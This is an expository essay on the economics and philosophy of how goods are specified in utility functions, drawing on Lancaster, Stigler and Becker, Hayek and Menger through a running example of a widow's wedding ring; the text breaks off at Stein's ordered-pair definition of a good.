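# Can goods be specified objectively in a utility function when people see the same object differently?

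## What a utility function is defined over

A utility function assigns a number to each thing a person might get, with higher numbers for things the person prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe how consumers choose, and decision theorists use them to determine which choices are rational. Computer scientists use a similar function, called a reward function, to train AI systems. In each case, someone must specify what the things are before assigning numbers to them.

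Specifying the goods is often easy, but it gets harder when two people see the same object differently. To a scrap dealer, an 18-carat wedding ring weighing four grams is three grams of gold plus some alloy, worth about $400. To the widow who wore it for forty years, it is a keepsake of her husband. If the ring is listed as a single item, it is unclear whether the dealer and the widow are assigning numbers to the same item. Here the *object* is the ring itself, regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and the *good* is whatever a person values and assigns a number to. The dispute is over whether an objective description of the object can serve as the good, or whether the good must also include each person's view of the object.

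### Preference, ordinal utility and expected utility

A preference compares two alternatives, as when the widow prefers keeping the ring to having $400. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, imagine a questionnaire covering every pair of alternatives in a set X. For each pair x and y, the person can answer that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. The answers form a preference relation if they are complete (she can compare any two alternatives) and transitive (if she likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, she likes x at least as much as z).

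An ordinal utility function turns those answers into numbers. It is any function u for which u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y. On a finite set one always exists, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by constructing one. They assign 1 to the alternatives the person likes least, remove those, assign 2 to the least liked of the remainder, and continue until none are left. The numbers record only the ranking, so 1, 2, 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 50, 51. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on economists' models of choice, takes care to correct the misreading that utility in this sense is a kind of pleasure people try to accumulate.

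A ranking of prizes isn't enough to compare gambles on them. If we number prizes by rank, an even chance of prizes 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average for an even chance of prizes 0 and 5. If we renumber the top prize from 5 to 10, the ranking stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the solution found by Frank Ramsey and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which is to ask people about lotteries.

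Say the widow has lost her ring, and she may get it back, get an exact copy from the insurer, or get nothing. Put 1 on her own ring and 0 on nothing. Now offer her the copy for certain, or a lottery with probability p of her own ring and otherwise nothing, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.1, the copy has utility 0.1. A dealer who had lost the same ring from his stock would hold out until p reached 1, because a copy melts down to the same gold. The expected utility of a lottery L is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, weighted by their probabilities:

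EU(L) = Σ pₖ u(Oₖ)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit this formula if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy two more axioms. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change how the person ranks them. The resulting utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

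The widow's figure of 0.1 depended on her own ring and the copy being separate entries. If the insurer's list had contained a single entry, "one 18-carat ring, four grams", nobody could have asked her the question.

The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. He began with a list of states of the world, which the person is uncertain about, and a list of outcomes, which the person cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. One of his axioms requires the person to rank outcomes the same way in every state, so each outcome must be described in enough detail for its ranking to stay fixed. Suppose a jeweller once resized the widow's ring and may have handed back somebody else's. She might prefer "a ring like this in her drawer" to $400 if the ring is her own, but prefer the $400 if it is a stranger's. This violates the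 axiom unless the list separates "her own ring in her drawer" from "a stranger's ring in her drawer".

All these theories start from a set of alternatives that someone has already drawn up, and they put very few conditions on it. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, require only that the alternatives exclude one another and together cover the relevant possibilities. Economists usually fill the set with bundles of goods, and philosophers with propositions, such as "the widow keeps the ring". Bundles are a problem because whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out.

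Listing too few goods is a worse error than listing too many. Listing the ring and its copy separately does no harm, because the dealer can give both the same number. But if the list merges them, the widow has to give one number to two things she ranks far apart, so no number can represent her preference between them.

### Four ways to differ over one ring

People who value an object differently may have different beliefs about it. The dealer may think a plated ring is solid gold, and the widow may be cherishing the stranger's ring by mistake. These differences shrink as people learn the facts, and expected utility theory represents them in the probabilities, separately from the utilities. An observer who ignores beliefs can badly misjudge what someone prefers. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison beside Juliet because he wrongly thinks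 she is dead. He chose death when he could in fact have eloped with her, but it would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death.

They may also want the object for different purposes. The dealer plans to melt the ring, and the widow plans to keep it. Much of their disagreement goes away if we ask them about results instead of the ring, since both know that melting it yields $400 and leaves no keepsake.

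People who agree on the facts about an object and on what to do with it can still experience it differently. Suppose the husband's sister knows the ring's whole history and would also keep it in a drawer. Holding it comforts the widow, but the sister feels only the loss. A milder, everyday case that Dietrich and List mention is someone for whom a latte and a flat white are the same drink, and who is therefore indifferent between them.

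Finally, two people may agree on every feature of an object but care about those features to different degrees. The widow's daughters both know that the ring would sell for $400, and both see it as their mother's wedding ring, but one would sell it for $500 and the other would refuse $5,000. This is the only one of the four differences that is plainly a difference of taste in the ordinary sense.

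The dealer and the widow could have exactly the same tastes and still value this ring differently, because they have different relationships to it. The dealer may have a wedding ring of his own that he would never melt down. A theory that explains the difference by giving him a taste for cash and her a taste for keepsakes would wrongly predict that he would melt his own ring too.

### Separating what a person sees from what a person values

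Dietrich and List give a way of writing this down. They keep two sets, the alternatives as an outside modeller describes them and the alternatives as the agent perceives them. In each context a "perception function" takes every item in the modeller's set to an item in the agent's set. The agent's ranking of perceived items stays put, and her ranking of the modeller's items follows from it. Write c for the perception function, put a number v on each perceived item in place of a rank, and a person's valuation of an object x becomes

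U(x) = v(c(x))

Here c(x) is the person's *construal* of the object: the features she notices, her beliefs about it and the meaning she gives it. The function v gives the value she puts on what she construes.

Suppose the widow values four grams of 18-carat gold at $400 and the memory of her marriage at another $4,600. If she finds her ring in a tray of scrap and doesn't recognise it, c(ring) is some gold and she would pay $400. When she reads the inscription, c(ring) becomes gold and a keepsake, and she would pay $5,000, although the ring and v are unchanged.

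People can also come to see an object differently without learning anything new, unlike in the tray example. With the funeral bill in front of her, the widow may see only what the ring would sell for. In the morning she may see her marriage in it, and by evening only the sale price again. Dietrich and List argue that new information cannot explain this switching, at least without enormously expanding the list of outcomes, because learning in the standard theory only rules possibilities out. In their account, different properties of the ring become salient at different times.

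Differences in belief and experience belong in c, and differences in how much people care about agreed features belong in v. Purpose is hard to assign to just one of them. Because the dealer plans to melt the ring, he treats weight and purity as the features that count, which is a matter of construal, but he has that plan because of what he values.

One weakness of the formula is that it will fit almost any behaviour if c and v are both left free. The dealer may make the same $400 offer because he never noticed the inscription, or because he noticed it and puts no value on another family's memories. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. If someone picks coffee over peppermint tea, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model in which she attends only to the colour of the cup predicts her choice as well as one in which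 she attends to the taste. Schwarz finds no informative account in Dietrich and List of what makes one property, rather than another, the basis of a choice.

Modest restrictions give the model some content. For example, if at most three yes-or-no properties can be salient at once, a person can sort alternatives into at most 2³ = 8 levels of desirability, and a ninth would refute the hypothesis. This answers the charge that the model is empty, but it doesn't establish which construal the dealer has.

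### Three senses of "objective"

An objective specification differs from objective utility. A specification describes an object without settling how good it is. Objective utility, as Weirich explains in *Utility, Objective*, is value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. For example, health is good for a baby even though the baby has no opinion about it. People can mean at least three things by calling a specification objective.

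People who call a good's specification objective may mean that it is *checkable*: an observer can tell whether something meets it without consulting the person who values it. When there is no uncertainty, the standard practice among economists who study whole systems of markets is to specify a commodity by its physical characteristics and by where and when it is available (Safra, *Contingent Commodities*). For example, an assayer can check whether a ring meets the specification "a four-gram 18-carat gold ring, in Antwerp, on 1 March".

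People who call a specification of goods objective may mean that it is *common*, the same for everyone. A specification can be checkable without being common. If a dealer sorts rings by weight and purity while a widow sorts them by inscription, a stranger with scales and a magnifying glass can verify both classifications, even though they differ. Conversely, "a ring that comforts its wearer" is the same definition for everyone, but nobody can apply it without asking the wearer.

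Weirich notes that some theorists attach value to a parcel of land, and others to a particular person's owning it, since the same field does more for a peasant than for a land baron. On the second approach, "the widow owns the ring" can be checked and can go on everyone's list of goods, but one ring becomes as many goods as it has possible owners.

Or they may mean that it is *fixed*, the same from one context to the next. If scrap is defined as any ring worth more melted than resold, the definition is common to everyone, and anyone who knows the two prices can apply it. But the same ring could be scrap on Monday and jewellery on Tuesday if prices change.

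Trying to hold a good fixed can also make its description harder to check. Asked to rank "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", most people would want to know whether it is breakfast time or a hot afternoon. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* therefore follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in requiring that a description include "everything that matters to the agent". Although the time of day is easy to check, only the agent can settle whether the description includes everything that matters.

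The domain of a utility function may have to include odd things, such as the order in which a good's features are listed. Osborne and Rubinstein report on about 1,300 responses to a 36-question survey about holiday packages. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with a four-star hotel and food rated 17, for $574, but one listing gave the price last and the other gave it near the front. Almost everyone said they were indifferent between the two. Yet a quarter of the participants ranked a third Paris weekend differently against each listing, which made their answers inconsistent. The survey was long and the trips were imaginary, so carelessness probably explains part of this. Still, people's valuations were unsteady even though every fact in the listings was checkable and the same for everyone.

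Objectivity alone is easy to achieve. Weight, purity, place and date specify the ring in terms that are checkable, common and fixed, but the insurer's copy could satisfy that specification perfectly. It is harder to keep some of that objectivity while still distinguishing the things that the widow sees as different.

One approach, which goes back to the economist Kelvin Lancaster, specifies an object's measurable characteristics and derives everyone's utility from those. Another defines goods partly or wholly by how people see them. Friedrich Hayek took this approach, and Stein (2022) revived it in a new form in *Individuating Goods on Markets with a View Towards Ethics and Economics*. Many decision theorists instead build outcomes from the agent's own descriptions, adding detail until they include everything the agent cares about.

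## Specifying goods by objective characteristics

In 1966, and again in a 1971 book, Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want the characteristics that products contain, such as the vitamin C in an orange, rather than the products themselves. A laboratory can measure vitamin C without asking anyone whether they like oranges. If the utility function takes characteristics as its inputs, an observer can specify goods objectively even when people disagree about how much they value each characteristic.

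### One table for everyone

Lancaster's theory begins with a table, called the consumption technology, that lists how much of each characteristic a unit of each product contains. Here is an example for two foods, in arbitrary units per serving.

| | Food 1 | Food 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | 2 | 1 |
| Vitamin C | 1 | 3 |

Call the table B, a shopping list x, and the total characteristics in the shopping y. Then

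y = Bx

Three servings of each food, for example, contain 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9 units of protein and 3 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 12 units of vitamin C. Utility, U(y), depends only on these totals. In Wierenga's *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, the consumer chooses the shopping list that maximizes U(y), given the prices and a fixed budget.

Suppose Ann's utility function gives protein a weight of 3 and vitamin C a weight of 1. A serving of food 1 is worth 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 to her, and a serving of food 2 is worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Ben gives each characteristic a weight of 1, so food 1 is worth 3 to him and food 2 is worth 4. If the foods cost the same, Ann buys food 1 and Ben buys food 2, although they agree about what each food contains. In the notation U(x) = v(c(x)), Lancaster gives everyone the same c and lets v vary.

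An observer can also infer something about Ann's weights from her choice, because at equal prices, anyone who chooses food 1 must value a unit of protein at least twice as much as a unit of vitamin C. Once the observer knows someone's weights, he can predict how that person will respond to a food that doesn't exist yet. If a new food has 2.5 units of protein and no vitamin C, and costs the same as the others, Ann will switch to it (7.5 is more than 7) and Ben won't (2.5 is less than 4). A utility function defined over products wouldn't allow this prediction, because nobody would have ranked the new food. Polisson's *Goods Versus Characteristics* describes both kinds of model as central to empirical work in applied microeconomics.

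An economist can make some predictions from labels and prices without knowing anyone's weights. Suppose the first two foods each cost $1 a serving and the shopper has $6. Spending it all on food 1 yields 12 units of protein and 6 of vitamin C, and spending it all on food 2 yields 6 and 18. Mixtures of the two fall on the straight line between those points, which economists call the efficiency frontier. Suppose a rival food with 1.4 units of protein and 1.8 of vitamin C per serving also sells for $1. Six dollars' worth contains 8.4 and 10.8. Neither original food alone provides more of both for $6, but three servings of each do, with 9 and 12. So nobody who wants more of both characteristics will buy the rival food until its price drops to 92 cents.

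Wierenga also infers that nobody needs to buy more different products than there are relevant characteristics, so Ann and Ben never need a third food. Real shoppers may well buy one, because people sometimes want variety for its own sake. That is a problem for y = Bx, since variety is a property of the whole basket and appears in no column of B. It is less of a problem for specifying goods objectively, because anyone can count the different vegetables in a basket.

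This approach depends on an assumption that Lancaster called "universality and objectivity". In a passage that Wierenga quotes, "every consumer in the economy is assumed to see the same consumption technology". Universality lets one specification apply to all consumers, and that specification can be checked because it is objective. Lancaster expected people to differ much more in how they react to the characteristics than in how they assess what each product contains.

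The widow's ring is a hard case for Lancaster, because if the matrix B lists only weight and purity, her ring and the insurer's copy have identical columns. His defenders can add a row for whether a ring is the one exchanged at her wedding, a historical fact that a photograph or a jeweller's ledger might settle. The new row distinguishes the ring from the copy for everybody, and the dealer's utility function gives that characteristic zero weight.

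But the table then needs a row for every marriage. Lancaster thought the approach had much greater advantages when few characteristics were relevant, and he called finding them the fundamental operational problem. A single row, "comes from the buyer's own marriage", could replace all the marriage rows. But the ring would then score 1 for the widow and 0 for the dealer, so B would no longer be the same for both.

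### What prices show

If products are bundles of characteristics, their prices should reflect those characteristics. If the two foods cost $1 each, a unit of protein is worth 40 cents and a unit of vitamin C is worth 20 cents, since 2 × 40 + 1 × 20 and 1 × 40 + 3 × 20 both equal 100. The rival food is therefore worth 1.4 × 40 + 1.8 × 20 = 92 cents, which is the threshold found above. *Research on Product Characteristics* (Ladd, 1978) reviews dozens of studies that bear on this idea, many about farm products. In one, the amounts of nitrogen, phosphate and potash per ton accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the average price of mixed fertilizer. In another, width, weight, braking distance, fuel economy, legroom and a few other measurements accounted for a large share of the variation in American car prices.

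These results are good evidence that checkable characteristics matter to buyers. The fit is closest for fertilizer, where farmers in Iowa and Georgia want roughly the same chemistry. The results are weaker evidence that everyone sees products alike, because a market price combines many buyers' views without showing whether they agree. Ladd reports finding no study inconsistent with his hypotheses, but one of them is only that demand for a product depends on its characteristics, its price and people's incomes, and it is hard to imagine a study that would contradict this.

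Lancaster's own, stricter assumptions are harder to defend, and Ladd writes that few empirical studies are completely consistent with them. One is that more of a characteristic never makes a person worse off, but too much salt can spoil a soup. Another is that only the total of each characteristic matters, not how the characteristics are spread across products. On that assumption, a breakfast with sugar in the coffee and salt on the eggs is as good as one with salt in the coffee and sugar on the eggs.

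Some of the studies also suggest that a product's description has to cover more than the product itself. Creameries earned premiums for shipping butter regularly and for being close to the buyer's outlets, and at cattle auctions in Nebraska and Kansas, lots sold late in the sale fetched more than lots sold early. An observer can check each of these facts, so a description that includes them can still be objective, but they make it harder to know when the list of characteristics is complete.

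Ice cream poses a different problem because people pay for richness, which has no clear definition. Ladd knew of no measure of it except human judgment. Researchers had asked a panel of tasters to judge ice cream mixes, and related the judgments to fat level, flavour and overrun (the air whipped in during freezing). If a simple formula connects those three characteristics to richness, an economist can describe ice cream by them and leave out the tasters' judgments. If the formula is complicated, Ladd thought it better to include a measure of richness itself. Such a measure can still be checked, because the tasters are not the customers whose choices the economist wants to explain. But it depends on the tasters agreeing with each other, and on the customers tasting what the panel tastes.

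Some critics objected more generally that people get utility from what objective properties do for them, not from the properties themselves. In 1977 Ladd and Martin Zober answered with a model in which products supply characteristics, characteristics supply "consumption services", and utility depends on the services. Ladd compares the characteristics to a car's horsepower, weight and length, and the services to its acceleration, handling and ride. The characteristics remain objective, but what people value is one step further removed from what instruments measure. Ladd notes that this model yields the same three hypotheses about prices and demand as the simpler one. Studies that confirm only those hypotheses therefore can't show whether people value the characteristics or the services.

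The marketing scholar Brian Ratchford criticized the model in the June 1979 issue of the *Journal of Consumer Research* and proposed another way to make such theories operational. He had already complained in 1975 that Lancaster neglected perception. Ladd and Zober published a brief comment in the same issue. That October they circulated a longer answer, Ladd and Zober (1979), *Detailed Reply And Comment On Ratchford's Paper On Product Characteristics*. They explained that the editor's demand for brevity had kept them from presenting their full position.

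### The same tastes, with different skills

Lancaster let tastes vary and held the description of products constant. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) instead proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and look elsewhere for the causes of differences in behavior. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues over because they are there, will be there next year, and are the same to everyone.

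In their theory a household is a small factory. It buys market goods, such as concert tickets or flour, and combines them with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", such as music appreciation or meals. Utility depends on the commodities:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(market goods, time, skill, other inputs)

Commodities have no market price, but each has a shadow price, the cost to the household of producing one more unit. Two people with the same utility function can behave very differently if one of them produces a commodity more cheaply.

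This approach can explain why the widow and the dealer treat her ring differently. Suppose both value remembrance equally. The widow can produce a lot of it from her ring because she has forty years of marriage to draw on, while the dealer can produce none. He can produce plenty from his own wedding ring, so he melts hers and keeps his. But the philosopher John Broome objects that arguments of this type confuse the causes of a preference with the things preferred.

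Stigler and Becker's main worked example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker deny that his taste changes. In their model, the listener produces appreciation, M, from listening time, t, and skill, S. His skill depends on his education and on how much appreciation he has already produced.

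Suppose M = S × t, where M is the listener's appreciation of music, t is the hours he spends listening, and S is the appreciation he gets from each hour. Let an hour of his time be worth $20. As a beginner he has S = 1, so ten hours of listening produce ten units of appreciation at $20 each. After some years S has risen to 2, so a unit costs him $10. He now consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen.

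Whether he spends more hours listening depends on how much more appreciation he wants at the lower price. If he wants three times as much, he needs 30 units, which take 15 hours. If he wants only 50% more, he needs 15 units, which take 7.5 hours. So Stigler and Becker predict that listening time is more likely to grow with exposure when the demand for appreciation responds strongly to its price. They expected this to surprise readers, who tend to associate addiction with demand that hardly responds to price.

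The example leaves out the value of listening as an investment. Listening today builds skill for later, and Stigler and Becker subtract the value of that investment from today's cost. A twenty-year-old has decades longer to use the skill than a seventy-year-old, so the habit should be stronger in the young. Education also adds to skill, which in their view would explain why educated people listen to more good music.

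For a heroin user, the commodity in the utility function is euphoria, and past use makes later euphoria more expensive to produce. If demand for euphoria is insensitive enough to price, the user takes more heroin over time but gets less euphoria.

### Could the theory be wrong?

When a man goes to more concerts each year, Marshall can attribute this to a growing taste for music, and Stigler and Becker to a growing skill at appreciating it. His ticket purchases are consistent with both explanations. Stigler and Becker's commodities (Z) are common to everyone's utility function, but they aren't checkable, since nobody has ever observed a unit of music appreciation. Vitamin C, one of Lancaster's characteristics, is both common and checkable.

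The editor of the *American Economic Review* raised a related worry before publication. In April 1976 he wrote to Becker and Stigler that he and the referee liked the paper, but that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to generate any hypotheses that evidence could refute, even in principle. He thought the section on advertising was the most interesting and original.

The published paper partly answers this for addiction. It argues that economists can tell harmful addictions from beneficial ones by how strongly demand responds to price, with a weak response indicating a harmful addiction. It then predicts that taxes will barely reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods. This is circular, because if an economist has already classified addictions by how users respond to price, their response to a tax is little evidence for the theory. To avoid this, he would need to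 measure skill independently, for instance by testing whether practised listeners recognize themes that beginners miss, and then check whether the people whose skill had grown were the ones who consumed more.

Elsewhere Stigler and Becker make predictions about how observable things are related. They predict that older people will respond less than the young to a permanent change in their surroundings, because their skills suit the old conditions and they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. They also predict that people in rich countries will be more attentive to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are identical. These predictions could turn out to be false, but they also fit a theory in which the old like what they are used to, so confirming them would not establish that tastes are alike.

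Stigler and Becker write that their thesis that people share the same tastes cannot be proved directly, and that the choice between the two views of taste should rest on "comparative analytical productivities". They argue that an economist who explains behaviour by a difference in tastes stops there, while one who assumes the same tastes keeps looking, "often long and frustratingly", for differences in prices and incomes. This is a sensible reason for an economist to adopt the assumption, but a much weaker reason to believe that the widow's two daughters, who disagree so sharply about what the ring is worth to them, really have the same tastes and different skills. Stigler and Becker admit that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

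### Advertising and snake oil

Both theories have so far assumed that people know what they are buying, but Stigler and Becker drop that assumption when they discuss advertising. They point out that berries aren't food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. The household's output therefore depends on its knowledge, "whether real or fancied", and advertisers help to supply that knowledge.

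In their simplest version, Z = g × x, where Z is the amount of the commodity, x is the amount of the product, and g is how much of the commodity the buyer gets, or thinks he gets, from each unit of the product. Advertising raises g. The commodity's shadow price is the product's price divided by g. Suppose a brooch costs $100 and its owner thinks it gives her one unit of prestige. An advertising campaign persuades her that it gives two, so prestige now costs her $50 a unit. If the going rate for prestige is still $100 a unit, the jeweller can raise the brooch's price to $200, even though neither the brooch nor, on this account, her tastes have changed.

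Unlike the standard account of the time, the theory implies that firms facing perfect competition in the market for a commodity can still profit from advertising, and that their incentive to advertise may be greater the more competitive that market is. It also implies that the brooch competes directly with fur coats and large cars, because they supply prestige too, while two physically identical brooches can differ in what they supply if only one is advertised well. The commodity, prestige, therefore depends on what buyers believe about the object, and a physical examination of the brooch can't determine how much it supplies.

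Wierenga lists several authors, including Ratchford, who made the same objection to Lancaster. They faulted him for ignoring perception, since people respond to the characteristics they perceive. Wierenga, who tested the theory on Dutch shoppers' choices of vegetables, treats this as a gap to fill rather than a refutation. He replaces B with a table of perceived characteristics built from two parts. The first converts physical attributes into perceived ones, much as fat and air become richness. The second covers properties, such as status appeal, that advertising or word of mouth attaches to a product without any physical basis.

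This repair has a drawback, which snake oil illustrates. A chemist may find nothing in the bottle that cures anything, but people who believe it will cure them still buy it. A table of chemical characteristics alone would wrongly predict no sales. Adding the believed cure to the table corrects the prediction, but an observer can't fill in that entry without finding out what buyers think, so the specification is no longer checkable. It may still be common to everyone, since if the whole town believes in the oil, everyone faces the same B, even though B is wrong. If only half the town believes in it, the specification is no longer universal either.

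Putting beliefs into the table also makes it harder to tell from a choice whether people differ in their beliefs or their tastes. Suppose Ben, who weights protein and vitamin C equally, wrongly believes that food 1 has 4 units of protein. He expects 5 from food 1 and 4 from food 2, so he buys food 1, as Ann does. An observer could not tell his mistaken belief from her stronger taste for protein by looking at their receipts. Showing them both the laboratory's figures would reveal the difference, because Ben would switch and Ann would not. This test would not work for prestige, because no laboratory has a correct figure for it.

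When a characteristic has a correct value, economists can keep two tables, one for what people believe and one for what products contain. Currie and Steedman (2000), in *Consumer Perceptions of Commodity Characteristics*, extend Lancaster's approach this way to examine how inaccurate beliefs harm consumers and ask whether more accurate ones always leave them better off. More accurate beliefs can leave Ben worse off. Suppose he overrates both foods, believing that food 1 has 4 units of protein and food 2 has 5 of vitamin C. He expects a utility of 5 from food 1 and 6 from food 2, so he buys food 2 and gets 4, which is the best he could have done. If somebody then corrects him about food 2 alone, he expects 4 from it, switches to food 1, and gets 3.

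## Defining goods by how people see them

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1948) argued in *Individualism and Economic Order* that to explain what people do with things, we have to define the things by what those people think of them. Economists who keep one table for what foods contain and another for what Ben believes about them take the opposite view, because they still treat the laboratory's table as the true description of the goods. Hayek first published his argument in 1943, in the essay "The Facts of the Social Sciences", more than twenty years before Lancaster's theory.

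### Tools, food, medicine and money

A physicist calls something a lever regardless of its chemical composition or colour. Hayek uses this kind of example to show that whether things are of the same kind depends on the attributes we choose to sort them by. Social scientists have to choose attributes too, and the obvious candidates are physical ones, which anybody can measure.

Physical definitions do not work, because no physical property is one that every tool must have, and the same goes for food, medicine and money. Hayek, in *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, says that an ordinary hammer and a steam hammer have nothing in common except the purpose for which people think they can use them. He says the same of a mercury barometer and an aneroid one, which contains no liquid. Scientific terms such as "lever" also leave out some attributes, such as colour, but "lever" keeps the bar and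 the pivot, whereas "tool" leaves out every physical attribute.

A good can be defined by the relation between a purpose, a person who has that purpose, and an object that the person thinks is a suitable means to it. In Hayek's words, "the things are what people think they are". On this definition, a tablet is a medicine if Ann wants to get rid of her headache and thinks the tablet will do it, whether or not it works.

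So an observer who knows more about the tablet than Ann does doesn't understand her motives any better. Magic is the clearest example. If a man wears a charm to protect his life, our knowledge that charms do nothing doesn't help to explain why he wears it. Hayek thinks the same is true of ordinary medicine, and that we overlook it only because most people around us know roughly what we know. He also applies the point to parents and children. A man may raise a boy as his son because he believes he is the father, and a paternity test that nobody has seen doesn't help to explain how they treat each other.

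Runde (2001) points out in *Bringing Social Structure Back into Economics* that crediting people with our own superior knowledge can make matters worse. Suppose a village treats fevers with a drug that aggravates them. If we assume the villagers know this, we have to conclude that they want to harm their patients.

Hayek applies the argument to prices. The law of rent was originally the claim that when the price of a crop changes, the value of the land changes much more than the value of the other inputs. Hayek restates it as a claim about whichever input people know the fewest other uses for, which is usually land. But if a special fruit takes a rare skill to grow, a fall in demand for it may cut the wages of the skilled growers and leave the value of the land almost unchanged. An economist can't predict which will happen from a soil analysis, because it depends on what people believe they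 could do with the land and the skill.

In one sense these facts are still objective, since what Ann thinks of the tablet doesn't depend on who is studying her. But a specification built from her opinions, like the table that listed the cure people believed snake oil provided, can't be checked, and it is common to everyone only if everyone agrees with her. Hayek grants that if everyone had identical knowledge and beliefs, it wouldn't matter whether we called a good objective or subjective. Lancaster later assumed something close to this when he gave every consumer the same table. Hayek thought that treating knowledge as the same for all people was "a source of constant errors", because each person has only fragments of it and the fragments often conflict.

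### Menger's imaginary goods

Seventy years earlier, Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, had also denied in *Principles of Economics* that being a good is a property of the thing itself. He held that a thing is a good only if there is a human need, the thing has properties that can help satisfy it, people know this, and they have enough control over the thing to use it. If any of these conditions lapses, the thing stops being a good. For example, oranges on a ship could cure a crew with scurvy, but they aren't yet a good for that purpose if nobody aboard knows that they work.

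Unlike Hayek, Menger requires a good to have the power people ascribe to it. He calls charms, love potions, divining rods and most cosmetics "imaginary goods", and expects them to become fewer as people learn more. So the bottle of snake oil is an imaginary good for Menger and a medicine for Hayek. Hayek's definition suits a utility function meant to predict who will buy the bottle, while Menger's is more useful for judging whether the buyers' needs were met.

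In *An Ontology of Economic Objects*, the philosopher Gloria Zúñiga (1999) develops Menger's side of this. She imagines buying red apples for a pie because they look sweet, but someone has ripened them artificially and the pie comes out sour. Her belief that the apples are sweet makes them a good in her eyes, but their chemistry determines whether that belief is true.

Her other example, counterfeit money, is harder for Hayek to answer. Several people may accept a forged note as money before a bank checks it and refuses it. If money is whatever somebody thinks is money, the note was money until then. Zúñiga says it never was, because the law and the central bank determine which notes are genuine, and one person's mistake doesn't change that. People make those rules, so Hayek could accept them as a kind of opinion. But then it is the whole society's opinion that makes a note money, and a shopkeeper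 holding a forgery can be wrong about what he has.

### What the physical facts still settle

Beliefs can't increase the number of objects. If the dealer and the widow see the same ring differently, there is still only one ring, so they can't both take it home.

Physical facts also determine whether an object does what people want from it, so an observer can't ignore them entirely. A chemist who knows that snake oil is inert can't use that to explain why people buy their first bottle, but she can predict that they will still be ill next month and that some of them will stop buying. They stop because their opinion has changed, as Hayek would say, but an observer who knew only their opinions wouldn't have predicted the change. This is consistent with Hayek's claim about motives. But his stronger claim, that learning more about a good can never affect our explanation of its price, holds only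 if we take people's beliefs as given.

People often recognise a banknote or a revolver by its physical properties, and Hayek denies only that those properties can appear in the definition of money or of a weapon. Runde defends him against the economist Tony Lawson, who had accused him of neglecting the material side of economic life. On Runde's reading, material facts do matter, but they influence what people do through how people conceive of them. Social scientists may also say that the beliefs they use to explain behaviour are false. If a society believes that a god founded its institutions, we need that belief to explain its politics, but we can still argue that no god founded them.

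### Judging other minds by our own

An observer can see a man swallow a tablet, but can't see whether the man thinks it is a medicine, a sweet or a poison. If goods are defined by people's purposes and beliefs, the observer has to attribute these without observing them.

Hayek replies that we do this all the time, by analogy with our own minds, and that it nearly always works. If a man runs from a boulder rolling towards him, we know why, even if we have never seen a boulder roll before, because we might have done the same. The method also works with unfamiliar objects. A visitor to a distant society may learn nothing from the shape of a cowrie shell, but if he realises that people there use the shells as money, much of their behaviour will make sense, because he already knows what money is.

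Hayek concedes that we can never be certain, and may be wrong in one case in a thousand. He also expects the method to get worse as people's lives become less like ours. Our most concrete ideas, such as the particular ways we express emotions, fail first, while more abstract ones, such as food, a weapon or a gift, remain useful longest. Where the analogy fails completely, he thinks it makes no sense to speak of a mind.

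The boulder is an easy case because almost everyone wants to avoid being crushed. The widow's ring is harder. An observer who sees her refuse $400 for it can guess that it is a keepsake, since he probably has keepsakes of his own. But he can't tell by analogy whether she would accept an exact copy or sell at $5,000. Reasoning this way also makes him more likely to assume that she sees the ring as he would, and so to miss the differences he is trying to find. If the dealer reasons by analogy from his own trade, he may conclude that she is holding out for a better price.

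Runde makes the analogy more plausible by stressing that people learn their concepts from parents, teachers and peers, which helps explain why almost everyone agrees on whether a given lump of wood and metal is a hammer. This supports the analogy well for hammers and banknotes, whose uses a whole society teaches, but less well for keepsakes, because a society can teach a person what a keepsake is without teaching her which ring is her keepsake. Lourenço, in *Hayek's "Scientism" essay*, agrees that attitudes are central to the social sciences but criticizes the contrast between science and ordinary experience that Hayek uses to argue that we need similar minds to understand those attitudes.

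Defining goods by attitudes also builds some of the explanation into the definition. Hayek points out that when we say a person has food, we already imply that he knows he can eat it. "He ate it because it was food to him" therefore explains less than it seems to. Hayek accepts that facts can't refute such a theory, and says we can test only whether its assumptions hold in a particular case. For the ring, we would have to find out what the widow thinks of it.

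### One car, two goods

Stein tries to keep the object and the person's view of it together. Al, a teenager, wants a used car to drive. Bob, a scrap dealer, wants the same car to strip. They want the same thing in the sense that only one of them can have it, but different things in the sense that a wreck would do for Bob and be useless to Al. If we define the good as the car, we leave out this difference, and if we define it by what each of them is after, we leave out the fact that they are competing for the same car.

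His solution is to make a good an ordered pair of an object x and a description φ:

G⟨x, φ⟩

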